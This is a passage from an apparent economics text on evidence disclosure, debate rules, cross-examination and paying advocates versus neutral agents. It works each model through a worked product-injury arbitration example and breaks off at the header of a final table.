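The theorem matters for disclosure because, when showing a report is costly, the arbitrator and the claimant who is just undecided about showing it hold different beliefs. In the earlier case, showing a report cost $9,000, a tenth of full damages, and the claimant had a 75 per cent chance of holding one. Alone, he is undecided at 0.44, because showing the report brings him 0.34 after the cost, and the arbitrator's belief is also 0.34 if he stays silent.

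Suppose the arbitrator also sees the result of the 80/10 test, which the claimant does not yet know. He thinks the claim is more likely to be true than she will after his silence, so he expects the test to raise her belief, from 0.34 to about 0.39 on average. Showing his report still brings him only 0.34 after the cost, so he keeps quiet. Claimants with somewhat better reports do the same, until the threshold settles at about 0.56.

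When there is a penalty for hiding, the gap is reversed. The undecided claimant has a report of 0.24. Silence again leaves the arbitrator's belief at 0.34, and the $9,000 penalty reduces his return from silence to 0.24. He has less confidence in his claim than she would have after silence, so he expects the test to lower her belief to about 0.29. Hiding is then worth only 0.19, so he shows the report.

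| | Threshold with no other evidence | Threshold when the arbitrator also sees the test |
|---|---|---|
| Showing costs $9,000 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Neither costs anything | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hiding costs $9,000 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

In the middle row, the undecided claimant has the same belief as the arbitrator does after silence. He has no reason to expect the test to shift her belief in either direction, so the threshold does not change.

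A second party's evidence affects the claimant in the same way as the test. Under a disclosure cost, the claimant discloses less when the maker discloses more, so economists call their choices strategic substitutes. Under a concealment cost, more disclosure by one side leads the other to disclose more, which makes the choices strategic complements. These effects are the same whether the second party is an opponent or an ally, because the claimant cares only that more evidence is coming and that he expects it to pull the arbitrator toward his own view. Kartik and colleagues point out that a claimant who discloses less for this reason is not free-riding, which means leaving a shared job to someone else, since the effect occurs even between opponents, who share no job.

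### An opponent who leaves the decision-maker worse off

When there is a disclosure cost, a second party supplies its own evidence but also discourages the first party from disclosing. Kartik and colleagues give an example in which the discouragement outweighs the new evidence, even though the two parties want opposite things.

The decision-maker starts with a belief of one half, and each party has an 80 per cent chance of holding a report. Three reports in ten are conclusive. The rest are weak and point the right way 70 per cent of the time. Showing a report costs 0.36 of full damages, or $32,400 if full damages are $90,000. The decision-maker's loss is the square of the gap between her award, as a share of full damages, and the truth, which is 1 or 0. If she believes the truth is 1 with probability b, her best award is b and her expected loss is b(1 − b).

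Suppose only the claimant speaks in 1,000 disputes. He holds a report in 800 of them, and it favours him in 400. Of those 400 reports, 120 are conclusive and 280 are weak. A weak report is just worth showing because it brings him 0.34 (0.70 minus 0.36), while silence would leave the arbitrator at 0.31. She therefore sees 400 reports and hears nothing in the other 600 disputes. Her average loss is 0.1864.

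When the maker also takes part, each side still shows conclusive evidence in its favour, but neither shows weak reports. If the arbitrator expected the claimant to show his weak reports and he hid one, the maker would produce conclusive evidence against him only about 7 per cent of the time. Otherwise the maker's silence would help the claimant, and the arbitrator would arrive at 0.37. Hiding the report would bring the claimant 0.3414 on average, slightly more than the 0.34 he would get by showing it, so he hides it. The maker hides weak reports for the same reason. In equilibrium, the arbitrator sees conclusive evidence in 240 disputes and stays at one half in the other 760. Her average loss rises to 0.19.

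The increase is only about 2 per cent, and it depends on a very high cost and on a margin of 0.0014 in the claimant's calculation. The example proves that an opponent can do harm, but it is not evidence that the harm is usually large. It also leaves out the third yardstick, the procedure's cost. The claimant spends an average of about $13,000 per dispute on showing reports when there is no opponent, while the two sides together spend about $7,800. An arbitrator who counted those expenses might accept the slightly less accurate awards that come with an opponent.

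In this example, a higher cost of showing evidence can help the arbitrator. At a cost of 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the maker shows nothing, because he expects an award of about 0.37 if he stays silent and proof that clears the product would cost him 0.38. The claimant then goes back to showing his weak reports, and the arbitrator's loss returns to 0.1864. A reform that cut the cost of producing documents from 0.38 to 0.36 could therefore leave her worse informed. She can also end up worse informed if a party becomes more likely to hold evidence.

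A neutral investigator can cause the same problem, because Kartik and colleagues' reasoning applies to any other source of evidence. An arbitrator who can get a limited investigation for free may therefore do better by committing in advance not to use it. This doesn't happen with the 80/10 test in the table above, because that test alone gives her more than the claimant's reports would. With a weak test, she could lose more from the claimant's missing reports than she gains from the test.

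Disclosure costs are central to litigation, so Kartik and colleagues say their results qualify the argument, made by Shin among others, that adversarial procedures bring out more information. Concealment costs are more likely to dominate where the law penalises withholding information. American prosecutors, for example, must hand over evidence that favours the defence, and financial advisers owe their clients duties of candour. In the model, an additional party always helps the decision-maker in such settings, because it brings its own evidence and leads the others to disclose more.

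Both conclusions depend on parties who value every rise in the decision-maker's belief equally, as a claimant does when his award is proportional to it. The result that a second party changes nothing when messages are free holds more generally, for any party that always prefers a higher belief or always prefers a lower one. When messages are costly, though, Kartik and colleagues show that some other preferences reverse the pattern, so that with a disclosure cost, more evidence from one side leads to more from the other. A claimant who needs only to meet a fixed standard of proof does not value every rise equally, and neither does a defendant who is disproportionately afraid of a ruinous award.

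The parties in this model also receive their reports by chance. When they must pay for evidence instead, one side's investment tends to reduce the other's. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, a 2017 paper by the same three economists, finds that a decision-maker may in that case prefer to consult just one biased expert.

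## Judges who can hear or check only part of the case

Most of the models so far assume that a party can prove any fact it holds and that the arbitrator has time to examine everything the parties show her. In real disputes, often neither assumption holds. A shipping record may prove that a product did not come from one factory without proving which factory it did come from. Economists call this partial provability, meaning that a party can prove some true statements but not the whole truth. An arbitrator may also have only one day to hear a case that involves a hundred studies.

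### Proving a rival wrong

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied such cases when informed parties speak in turn and the decision-maker knows very little about what they want or how they will behave. They looked for rules of inference that would lead her to the full truth, and found that surprisingly little proof is enough when she knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, summarise the result as an equilibrium in which she believes one party's claim unless its rival refutes it.

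For example, suppose the product that injured the claimant came from one of five batches, A to E. Once the arbitrator decides which, a toxicologist will set the award, which would be $10,000, $30,000, $50,000, $70,000 or $90,000 respectively. Both sides know the true batch and the award for each batch, but the arbitrator knows neither. Nobody can prove which batch it was, but the maker can disprove any wrong one, for instance with a record showing that the batch never left the warehouse. The arbitrator announces that she will accept the batch the claimant names unless the maker disproves it, in which case she will accept the batch the maker names.

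If the true batch is B, the claimant gets $30,000 by naming it, because the maker has no proof against it. If he names D instead, the maker disproves D and names A, and the claimant gets $10,000, so he does best to tell the truth. The arbitrator reaches the right answer even though she doesn't know which batch either side wants her to pick and the claimant has proved nothing.

The maker needs less proof here than the opponents in Milgrom and Roberts's argument, who could each produce the whole file, but his records must be able to disprove any false claim. If he has records for every batch except D, the claimant names D and collects $70,000. The two sides must also want opposite things, since a maker who preferred the false claim to the true one would not dispute it.

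### Five tests and time for two

Glazer and Rubinstein studied a judge who lacks the time to check all the evidence. Applied to the injury dispute, their model would have five laboratory tests of equal weight, each independently as likely to favour one side as the other. The claimant deserves to win if at least three favour him. Both sides know all the results, and each can show only tests in its own favour. The arbitrator knows none of them and can check only two. If she could check three, she could always decide correctly by asking the claimant for three favourable tests.

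The claimant deserves to win in 16 of the 32 equally likely patterns of results, so an arbitrator who heard nothing would be wrong in 16.

If only the claimant speaks and any two favourable tests are enough to win, he wins wrongly whenever exactly two tests favour him, which happens in 10 patterns of results. The arbitrator does better if she groups tests 1, 2 and 3 together and tests 4 and 5 together, and requires both of his tests to come from the same group. Anyone with three favourable tests has two in the same group, so every deserving claimant wins. An undeserving one wins only if his two favourable tests are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. The verdict is therefore wrong in four patterns, and Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no rule for a single speaker gives fewer wrong verdicts.

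If each side shows one test at the same moment, the minimum is five wrong verdicts. One of the best rules arranges the tests in a ring, with test 5 next to test 1, and lets the maker win only if his test is next to the claimant's. A claimant with three tests in a row wins by showing the middle one. In ten of the patterns, each side has to guess what the other will show and wins half the time, which gives five wrong verdicts on average.

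The best procedure lets the maker see the claimant's test before he answers. It leaves three wrong verdicts under the following rule.

| Claimant opens with | Maker wins by answering with | Claimant can win this way if he holds |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | Test 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Test 2 | Test 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| Test 3 | Test 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Test 4 | Test 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| Test 5 | Test 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

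The arbitrator still checks only two tests, but she can learn the results of others. If the claimant opens with test 2 and the maker can answer with neither 3 nor 5, she knows that both of those favour the claimant. She is wrong in three cases: the claimant wins when only tests 1 and 2 favour him, wins when only tests 3 and 4 do, and loses when tests 1, 3 and 5 do.

No other table leads to fewer mistakes. There are ten ways to hold exactly three tests, and the claimant has only five openings. An opening that wins with two tests covers three of the ten, but it also mistakenly lets through a claimant who holds only those two. An opening that requires three tests covers just one. Two openings that win with two tests and three that require three can cover at most nine of the ten, so the arbitrator makes at least three mistakes. Every other mix leads to at least as many.

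### Why the strength of a reply depends on what it answers

Under this rule, test 2 defeats test 1 but test 3 does not, although all the tests are equally informative. The maker would answer test 1 with test 2 if he could, so answering with test 3 reveals that test 2 favours the claimant. The claimant then deserves to win in three of the four patterns that remain possible. If the maker does answer with test 2, the arbitrator can infer that the claimant had no stronger opening, and the claimant deserves to win in only one of the five remaining patterns.

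If the order is reversed, so that the claimant opens with test 3 and the maker answers with test 1, the claimant still wins. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule contains a pair of arguments like this, in which neither defeats the other.

The arbitrator has no reason to abandon the rule once she has heard both sides, because its verdict is more likely to be right given how they play. In another equilibrium, which Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural, the claimant shows the first test that favours him, the maker shows the next one that favours him, and the arbitrator assumes that any test they skipped went against the party who skipped it. This equilibrium produces seven wrong verdicts instead of three, so an arbitrator gains by choosing the better rule and telling the parties in advance.

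People may already judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had just shown that it had worsened in Bangkok. Half chose Manila as the most persuasive reply, and at most 21 per cent chose any one of Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78 per cent of another 62 students chose Brussels.

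Those students might have thought that nearby cities have similar schools. Another question therefore used an expert's daily reports on two television channels. Of 58 students, 69 per cent thought Wednesday's report was a better answer to Tuesday's than Thursday's was. Glazer and Rubinstein said more experiments were needed to test their intuition. The surveys measured which replies students expected to persuade, not whether listeners who think this way reach better verdicts.

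The optimal table would be hard to explain, and people can more easily follow a rule such as "answer a city with one from the same region". With two cities in the Far East and three elsewhere, that rule leaves seven wrong verdicts, and no debate rule that uses only those two groups does better. Requiring a single speaker to show two cities from the same group leaves four. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein tried several other everyday vocabularies. The best rule they found, that the reply must concern a neighbour of the person the first speaker mentioned, left five wrong verdicts. In this model, then, hearing a second side beats the best single-speaker rule only if the judge can use a table that nobody would naturally put into words.

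Refutation works much better. Suppose the claimant names three tests that he says favour him, without showing any of them, and the maker wins if he can show that one of them does not. A deserving claimant can name three tests that do favour him, but an undeserving one has to include at least one that doesn't. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that this rule leads to no mistakes, although the arbitrator checks at most one test. They set it aside because they wanted to study how debaters respond to each other's arguments.

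The rule relies on a well-informed maker. Suppose he has the file 75 per cent of the time and otherwise can show nothing. An undeserving claimant then wins a quarter of the time, which makes four wrong verdicts in 32, the same number as under the best rule that hears only the claimant. If the maker has the file less often, the arbitrator does better to ignore him and have the claimant prove two tests.

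### Finding a good rule by computer

Glazer and Rubinstein could work out the best rule for five tests by hand. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, studied the general problem, partly with AI debate in mind. Their judge knows the possible scenarios and how likely each one is. The scenario determines which arguments each side can make. For every pair of arguments, she announces in advance the probability that each side will win, and the two sides then choose their arguments. She wants the rule with the smallest expected loss from picking the wrong side.

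A computer can score any given rule quickly. For each scenario in which the sides know each other's arguments, it solves a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, then averages the results. Finding the best rule is much harder. Heckett and Conitzer proved that even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete. For problems in this class, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly as the problem grows. Their proof shows that a fast way to decide whether an error-free rule exists would also solve the standard problem of satisfying a long list of logical conditions at once.

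A judge may not need the best rule if one side has far more evidence. In Heckett and Conitzer's example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but she does not know which side has the 32. Two economists want opposite answers, and she has time to check four examples from each. Both can find four, so she learns nothing by simply asking for them.

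The judge could instead rank every possible set of four examples at random, separately for each economist, publish the ranking, and decide for whoever presents the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 sets and the other from only 70, so the weaker side holds the top set about 0.2 per cent of the time. If she asked each economist for one example and ranked those, she would be wrong 20 per cent of the time. Although the ranking has nothing to do with wages, it favours the economist who has more to choose from. When the economists know each other's examples, Heckett and Conitzer's more elaborate rule reduces the error to below 0.004 per cent.

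These figures depend on a lopsided record. With a 21 to 19 split, the random ranking would pick the wrong side about 39 per cent of the time. The full table of verdicts would also have roughly 65 million rows and as many columns, and Heckett and Conitzer leave open how well debaters would play against a compressed description of it.

Extra evidence can hurt the side that deserves to win. In another of their examples, modelled on rock, paper, scissors, each side holds one argument and can work out from it which one the other holds. An error-free rule exists in this case. If the deserving side instead holds all three arguments, it can no longer tell which one its opponent has, and the error is at least one in six under any rule.

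### Cross-examination

Unlike a party who refutes a rival with proof, a lawyer who cross-examines a witness may have only questions, and the answers can make an honest witness look evasive. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but he warned that a lawyer could also use it to make the truth look false. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, modelled both effects.

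In the injury dispute, their model would have the claimant and the maker each pay to search for evidence, which either may fail to find. A first test always exists, and in their numerical example it points the right way 70 per cent of the time. In half of disputes a second test also exists, and it is conclusive. The arbitrator begins at even odds and rejects the claim if neither side shows her any evidence. A claimant with a favourable first test and an unfavourable second one shows the first, hides the second and hopes that the maker has not found it. Questioning the claimant gives the arbitrator a rough indication of whether he is hiding something, but no new evidence about the product.

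The maker's lawyer wants as many claimants as possible to fail, so he widens his questions until a failure only just persuades the arbitrator. With the figures from one of Fluet and Lanzi's examples, 302 of every 1,000 claimants who have found the evidence show only the first test and meet no contrary evidence from the maker. Of these 302, 175 deserve to win and 127 do not. If nobody questions them, they all win and the arbitrator makes 127 mistakes. Questioning makes 154 of them fail, half of whom deserved to win. The arbitrator then wrongly rejects 77 claims and wrongly accepts 50, so she still makes 127 mistakes. The lawyer's questions are skewed like the test a claimant would choose for himself, but in the maker's favour.

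Cross-examination also discourages both sides from searching for evidence. The claimant is less likely to win with what he finds, and the maker can rely on questions instead of evidence. Posner valued the threat of cross-examination because it deters misleading testimony. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, cross-examination makes misleading reports less likely but verdicts less accurate overall, because the arbitrator has less evidence.

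Redirect examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks further questions, limits the damage. If the maker's lawyer counts too many answers as failures, the claimant's lawyer can ask a question that separates the doubtful failures from the convincing ones. The maker's lawyer therefore counts only answers that would each justify a ruling against the claimant. In the same example, honest claimants fail 5 per cent of the time instead of 44, and those hiding a test fail 55 per cent of the time instead of 85. Fluet and Lanzi show that the arbitrator would learn just as much by questioning the claimant impartially herself, if she could ask the same questions.

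| Procedure | Claimant finds the evidence | Maker finds the evidence | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 84% | 41% | 77.4% |

An arbitrator who could see all the evidence would be right 85 per cent of the time. In this example, redirect makes up for the harm done by cross-examination, but the two together are only 0.6 percentage points better than no questioning. Fluet and Lanzi also tried a kind of questioning that tends to make everyone look evasive. Verdicts were then correct 71.7 per cent of the time with cross-examination alone and 76.0 per cent with redirect, both worse than with no questioning. They chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from trials.

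Cost matters as well as accuracy. Both sides usually spend less on searching when they expect questions, though some of that saving may go on preparing the questions. People disagree about whether American university students accused of sexual assault should be able to cross-examine their accusers at hearings. One proposal would have the accused submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful ones. If the examiner screened out questions that mainly trip up honest witnesses, this could serve the same purpose as redirect in Fluet and Lanzi's model, but it would not remove the chilling effect on the party who has to prove the case.

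## Rewarding the search for evidence: two advocates or one neutral agent

In Fluet and Lanzi's model, the prospect of questioning makes both sides search less. Searching takes effort that an arbitrator cannot see, so people need an incentive to do it. Dewatripont and Tirole studied how to pay people who gather evidence but have no interest in the outcome. They found that hiring two people with opposite assignments can cost less than hiring one to look at both sides, and that sometimes no payment will get one person to do both.

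An early version of the argument appears in Tirole's *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993). Tirole asked why governments do not behave as a single coherent body. A labour ministry defends wage earners, an industry ministry promotes industry, and no ministry has the job of maximizing social welfare.

### Two causes and three decisions

Suppose the arbitrator can award the claimant $90,000, $45,000 or nothing. There may be one piece of evidence for the claimant, such as a tissue sample that ties the injury to the product, and one for the maker, such as a medical record showing that the symptoms began earlier. A search for either piece costs $3,000 in effort and succeeds 25 per cent of the time, whatever happens in the other search. The arbitrator awards $90,000 if she sees only the claimant's evidence and nothing if she sees only the maker's. If she sees both pieces or neither, she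 awards $45,000.

In Dewatripont and Tirole's notation, the two extreme awards are decisions A and B, and the half award is the status quo. A search costs K and succeeds with probability x.

Dewatripont and Tirole assume that a contract can specify neither effort nor evidence, so pay can depend only on the decision. A claimant's lawyer, for example, may get a share of the damages but gets nothing extra for a well-argued case. Tirole leaves out the evidence because people find it hard to describe in advance what would count as useful information. The contract also cannot impose fines.

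The rule for awards needs some justification, because a failed search does not prove that there was nothing to find. Suppose each piece of evidence exists half the time, and a search finds an existing piece half the time. After a failed search, there is a one-third chance that the piece exists. If the arbitrator sees only the claimant's evidence, an award of $90,000 is therefore too large in a third of such cases, while half that amount is too small in the other two thirds. She should award the full amount if she considers an award that is too small more than half as bad as one that is too large.

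### What the searches cost

In 16 typical disputes where both searches are made, the arbitrator sees only the claimant's evidence in three, only the maker's in three, both in one and neither in nine.

Suppose she hires one consultant to search for each side and pays each a prize only if she makes the extreme award in that side's favour. Each consultant wins in three disputes out of 16, so a prize of $16,000 brings him $3,000 on average, which just covers the cost of his effort. In general, a consultant who searches wins the prize with probability x(1 − x), so the prize must be K/(x(1 − x)). The two consultants together cost $6,000 per dispute, or 2K. Neither earns a rent, meaning expected pay beyond the cost of his effort.

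Now suppose she hires one agent to search for both pieces and pays him the same prize for either extreme award. He wins the prize in six disputes out of 16 if he makes both searches and in four if he makes only one. With a prize of $16,000, he earns $6,000 on average from two searches, which cost him $6,000, and $4,000 from one search, which costs him $3,000, so he stops after one.

To get him to make the second search, the arbitrator has to make two extra wins in 16 worth $3,000, which takes a prize of $24,000. Writing w for the prize, the condition is

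2x(1 − x)w − 2K ≥ xw − K,

which gives w ≥ K/(x(1 − 2x)). His expected pay is then 2K(1 − x)/(1 − 2x). In the example, he wins $24,000 in six disputes out of 16, so he costs $9,000 per dispute, or 3K. His effort costs him $6,000, and the other $3,000 is rent. The general formula for the rent is 2Kx/(1 − 2x).

No other pattern of prizes does better. Paying the agent for the half award would reward him for finding nothing. Making one prize larger would discourage him from looking for evidence that could lose him that prize.

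That cancellation makes the second search hard to motivate. In 16 disputes, the second search wins the agent three prizes he would not otherwise have had, but loses him one he had already won. Such losses become more common as searches become more likely to succeed.

| Chance that a search succeeds | Prize for each of two advocates | Cost of two advocates | Prize for one agent | Cost of one agent |
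|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $33,300 | $6,000 | $37,500 | $6,750 |
| 25% | $16,000 | $6,000 | $24,000 | $9,000 |
| 40% | $12,500 | $6,000 | $37,500 | $18,000 |
| 45% | $12,100 | $6,000 | $66,700 | $33,000 |
| 50% | $12,000 | $6,000 | No prize is enough | – |

At 50 per cent, the agent wins a prize half the time whether he searches once or twice, so he gains nothing from the second search. Above 50 per cent, the second search lowers his chance of winning.

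The single agent is neutral between the claimant and the maker, but his pay gives him an interest in avoiding the half award. Iossa and Palumbo's investigator draws a fixed wage, so he has no such interest. He would also have no reason to search in this model, because his pay would be the same whether or not he searched.

Rent is a transfer to the agent and wastes nothing in itself, but it may lead the arbitrator to settle for less evidence. She could pay one agent $12,000 for a full award and have him look only for the claimant's evidence. That would cost her $3,000 on average, but in four out of 16 disputes her award would differ from the one she would make after both searches.

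The rent also depends on the agent having no money. If he could pay $3,000 for the appointment, the arbitrator would recover the whole rent. An entry fee would not help when searches succeed at least half the time, because it would not change what the second search is worth to him.

### Evidence that the searcher can hide

These calculations assume that whoever finds evidence hands it over. A single agent who finds both pieces gets no prize, so he would rather hide one. If he can, a second search can no longer cost him the prize, and $16,000 is enough to make him search again. He then wins in seven disputes out of 16, which costs the arbitrator an average of $7,000 per dispute, less than she would pay an agent who cannot hide evidence. But in the one dispute in 16 where he finds both pieces, she makes an extreme award when she should have split the difference.

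Tirole pointed out that this freedom to hide evidence can be useful when searches succeed more than half the time. If each search succeeds 60 per cent of the time, an agent who must hand over everything will make only one search, and the arbitrator's award will differ from the fully informed one in 60 per cent of disputes. An agent who may hide evidence will make both searches, and the award will differ from the fully informed one only in the 36 per cent of disputes in which the agent finds both pieces.

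An advocate searching for his own side's evidence may come across the other side's and hide it. Suppose the maker's consultant has a 10 per cent chance of coming across the tissue sample. In 7.5 per cent of disputes he will then have it while the claimant's consultant does not, and he will keep quiet. The arbitrator will make a half award when she should have found for the claimant, or reject the claim when she should have made a half award. Tirole called the resulting tendency to settle on the status quo "excessive balancing". A single agent instead errs towards extreme awards, because he gets paid only when the arbitrator makes one.

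### A check on the decision-maker

Dewatripont and Tirole also argue that advocates guard against abuse of authority. Suppose the arbitrator secretly favours the maker and awards nothing, although she has seen only the claimant's evidence. The claimant's consultant loses a $16,000 prize, so he has good reason to appeal. A single agent would receive his $24,000 for either extreme award, so he would have no reason to object.

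With these prizes, the check is only partial. If the arbitrator had seen both pieces of evidence and should have awarded $45,000, the claimant's consultant would get nothing from a successful appeal, so a purely hired advocate would not object, though the claimant himself would. The prizes should also come from someone other than the arbitrator, who could otherwise avoid paying them by always splitting the difference.

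### Paying for evidence instead of decisions

If the arbitrator could pay for evidence by contract, she could offer $12,000 for each piece. A single agent would then earn $3,000 on average from each search, enough to cover his effort, so he would make both searches and earn no rent. He would have no reason to hide anything, since two pieces that cancel out would still earn him $24,000. Tirole noted that one agent and two advocates are then equally good.

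The case for advocates therefore depends on how much pay depends on decisions, and Tirole admitted that he had overstated it. People close to a decision often remember when an official made a good case, even if he lost, and this can help his career. Most investigators probably face both kinds of reward.

*Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the analysis to contracts that depend on the information provided as well as on the decision. It concludes that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones, especially when each argues for a side. The injury dispute suggests one reason. A consultant who values a full award at $4,000 needs a prize of $12,000 instead of $16,000, so his expected pay falls from $3,000 to $2,250. If the arbitrator paid for evidence instead, she could offer him $9,000 for the tissue sample rather than $12,000. She would have to pay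 him extra to look for the maker's evidence, so she saves money only if he searches for the side he favours.

### Evidence that arrives in stages

Dewatripont and Tirole's consultants each search once, at the same time. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, gave them two periods to search. As before, each search costs $3,000, each piece of evidence exists half the time, and a search finds an existing piece half the time. A search in the first period therefore succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If it fails, the evidence is less likely to exist, so a second search succeeds only one time in six.

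Suppose the claimant's consultant finds the tissue sample in the first period. The maker's consultant can now achieve at best a half award, for which the original contract pays him nothing, so he stops looking. To keep him searching, the arbitrator has to pay him $18,000 for a half award, because one sixth of that is $3,000. She then has to pay him $36,000 for a complete win, because when neither side has found any evidence, he will look for it only if finding it earns him another $18,000.

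This contract is expensive because it also pays both consultants $18,000 when nobody finds anything. Each receives $18,000 on average for searches that cost him $5,250, a rent of $12,750. If neither side's evidence came out until the end of the second period, the arbitrator would not need to pay them for a half award. A prize of $28,800 would be enough, and the rent would fall to $1,500. The remaining rent arises because the prize must be large enough to motivate the less promising second search, which makes it larger than the first search requires.

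Beniers and colleagues showed that the arbitrator can save money by having the consultants take turns. The claimant's consultant searches first, for the usual $16,000 prize. If that search finds the claimant's evidence, the arbitrator then offers the other consultant $12,000 for a half award, and otherwise $12,000 for rejecting the claim. Neither consultant earns any rent, but each side gets only one search, so the chance of finding its evidence is 25 per cent instead of 37.5. Giving each consultant two periods in turn restores the 37.5 per cent and leaves each with a rent of $1,500, but the process takes twice as long.

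She cannot get the same saving by letting both search at once and rewriting the contracts halfway through, because the consultants would expect the better terms and put off searching until the second period. Beniers and colleagues suggest that hiring a third person for the later search could solve this.

Taking turns also weakens the argument for having two advocates. If the arbitrator can base pay on how the first search changed her provisional decision, she can pay a single agent $12,000 for moving it toward the claimant and another $12,000 for then moving it back toward the maker. He would make both searches without earning any rent.

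When many European governments draw up their budgets, spending ministries argue for money first and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Beniers and colleagues also describe an older explanation, by Rotemberg and Saloner (1995), for why one side might go first. If a firm will choose one option by default unless someone proves the case for another, supporters of the default need not search until that proof appears. If the arbitrator rejected claims by default, the maker's consultant would have to search only in the quarter of disputes in which the claimant's consultant had found something, and the average cost of searching would fall from $6,000 to $3,750.

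### Parties who bring their own stakes

Dewatripont and Tirole's arbitrator can always raise the prize. A consultant needs $12,000 to search without an opponent and $16,000 with one, so the arbitrator pays the extra $4,000. The claimant's and the maker's rewards instead come from the dispute itself. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* concerns such parties, who decide how much to spend on evidence and then whether to show it. When each party values every rise in the decision-maker's belief equally, more searching by one party leads the other to search less.

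For example, suppose the arbitrator starts out thinking each party is equally likely to be right, and awards each a share of $90,000 equal to her final probability that it is right. A quick search has a 20 per cent chance of giving a party conclusive proof of the truth, and a thorough search has a 60 per cent chance but costs $9,500 more. A party shows proof that helps it and hides proof that does not.

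First take the claimant alone. If the arbitrator expects a thorough search, she takes his silence as a bad sign and awards about $25,700. Favourable proof raises his award by about $64,300. A thorough search raises his chance of finding the truth by 40 percentage points, and the truth is in his favour half the time, so the thorough search is worth about $12,900 to him. If she expected a quick search, a thorough one would still be worth $10,000. He searches thoroughly in either case.

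When the maker also searches for evidence and the product is to blame, he cannot have proof that clears it. He therefore stays silent too, and his silence helps the claimant. If both sides search equally hard, an arbitrator who hears nothing from either still puts the probability that the product is to blame at one half. A claimant who missed the favourable proof would still get $45,000, so a thorough search would be worth only $9,000 to him. The same is true of the maker, so there is an equilibrium in which both search quickly.

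The arbitrator then sees conclusive proof in 200 of 1,000 disputes, compared with 300 when she hears only the claimant. Her average loss, again the squared gap between her award and the truth, rises from 0.143 to 0.2. In other equilibria, one side searches thoroughly and the other quickly, and her loss falls to 0.133. So whether the maker's presence hurts her depends on which equilibrium the parties reach.

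An ally with the same interests discourages the claimant even more. If the ally also searches thoroughly, he may produce the proof that the claimant missed, so searching thoroughly is worth only about $6,200 to the claimant.

The freedom to hide evidence also affects how much a party searches. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, find that more freedom to hide evidence can lead to more of it being disclosed. Suppose a test costs $8,000 and gives a result three times in four, with every level of support equally likely. A claimant who may hide a bad result pays for the test and shows every result above one third, as in the earlier example, so the arbitrator sees a result in half of all disputes. If the claimant had to disclose every result, he would not pay for the test and the arbitrator would see none.

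The two sides may also have very different amounts at stake. *Searching for evidence* (Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach, 2019) models a dispute between a firm that wants to merge with a rival and a regulator who opposes the merger. On each of three issues, there may be evidence for the merger, against it, both or neither. The firm has so much to gain that it investigates all three. The regulator's staff gain little from winning, except perhaps better career prospects, and may not investigate at all.

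Gössl and colleagues found that ruling one issue out of consideration can lead the regulator to search and improve the decision. Kusterer's dissertation presents the same model with formulas for working out an example. Suppose a search on an issue costs $3,000, each piece of evidence exists 30 per cent of the time, and winning is worth $22,000 to the regulator. With three issues open, the regulator does not search. With two, it searches both, and the judge's average loss falls by about a fifth, even though nobody investigates the third issue.

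At these probabilities, the improvement occurs only in a narrow range, when the regulator's benefit is between about $21,300 and $22,700. If each piece of evidence exists only 25 per cent of the time, the range of benefits at which closing an issue makes the regulator search is wider, but the judge's decisions become worse because losing the issue matters more than the extra searching.

### An adviser who disagrees

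In *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009), the decision-maker cannot pay for results and can only choose which adviser to ask. She and her adviser both want the right decision, but they may start with different opinions about what it is, and each knows the other's opinion. An adviser who disagrees with her searches harder but shares less of what he finds.

Suppose the arbitrator and a toxicologist both want the award to match the harm, and both measure a mistake by the square of its size in thousands of dollars. Each is uncertain about the harm, with a standard deviation of $10,000. A test would give a reading whose error has the same standard deviation, so the arbitrator would move her award halfway from her initial estimate to the reading.

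If the toxicologist shares her opinion, he expects an average squared error of 100 without the test and 50 with it, so the test is worth 50 to him. If his initial estimate is $10,000 higher than hers, he expects an error of 200 without the test, because he thinks her estimate is too low. He expects the test result to move her estimate toward his and reduce the error to 75, so the test is now worth 125 to him. Che and Kartik call this extra incentive the persuasion motive.

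He can also hide a reading. Suppose his search produces a reading half the time. He will hide any reading between about $2,900 and $22,900 below her initial estimate, a range she expects to contain more than a third of the readings he could get. He will show an even lower reading because it would convince him too. Knowing this, she reduces her award by about $1,500 when he reports nothing. Avoiding that reduction gives him another reason to search.

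If both advisers got a reading half the time, the one who agrees with the decision-maker would reduce her expected squared error by 25, and the one who disagrees would reduce it by about 20. The adviser who disagrees would need to get a reading about 63 per cent of the time to be equally useful. Whether he would do so depends on how quickly the cost of effort rises.

Che and Kartik find that the arbitrator should always prefer an adviser who disagrees with her slightly to one who agrees with her completely. The adviser who disagrees slightly hides so little that the loss is tiny compared with the benefit of his extra effort.

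An adviser who shares the decision-maker's opinion but wants a different award has less reason to search. He does not expect the test to move her toward the award he wants, because he thinks her estimate is right on average. Che and Kartik therefore distinguish differences of opinion from differences of preference. The table shows what the test is worth to different advisers if they disclose every reading and she does not penalize silence.

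| Adviser's initial estimate of the harm | What he wants | Value of the test to him |
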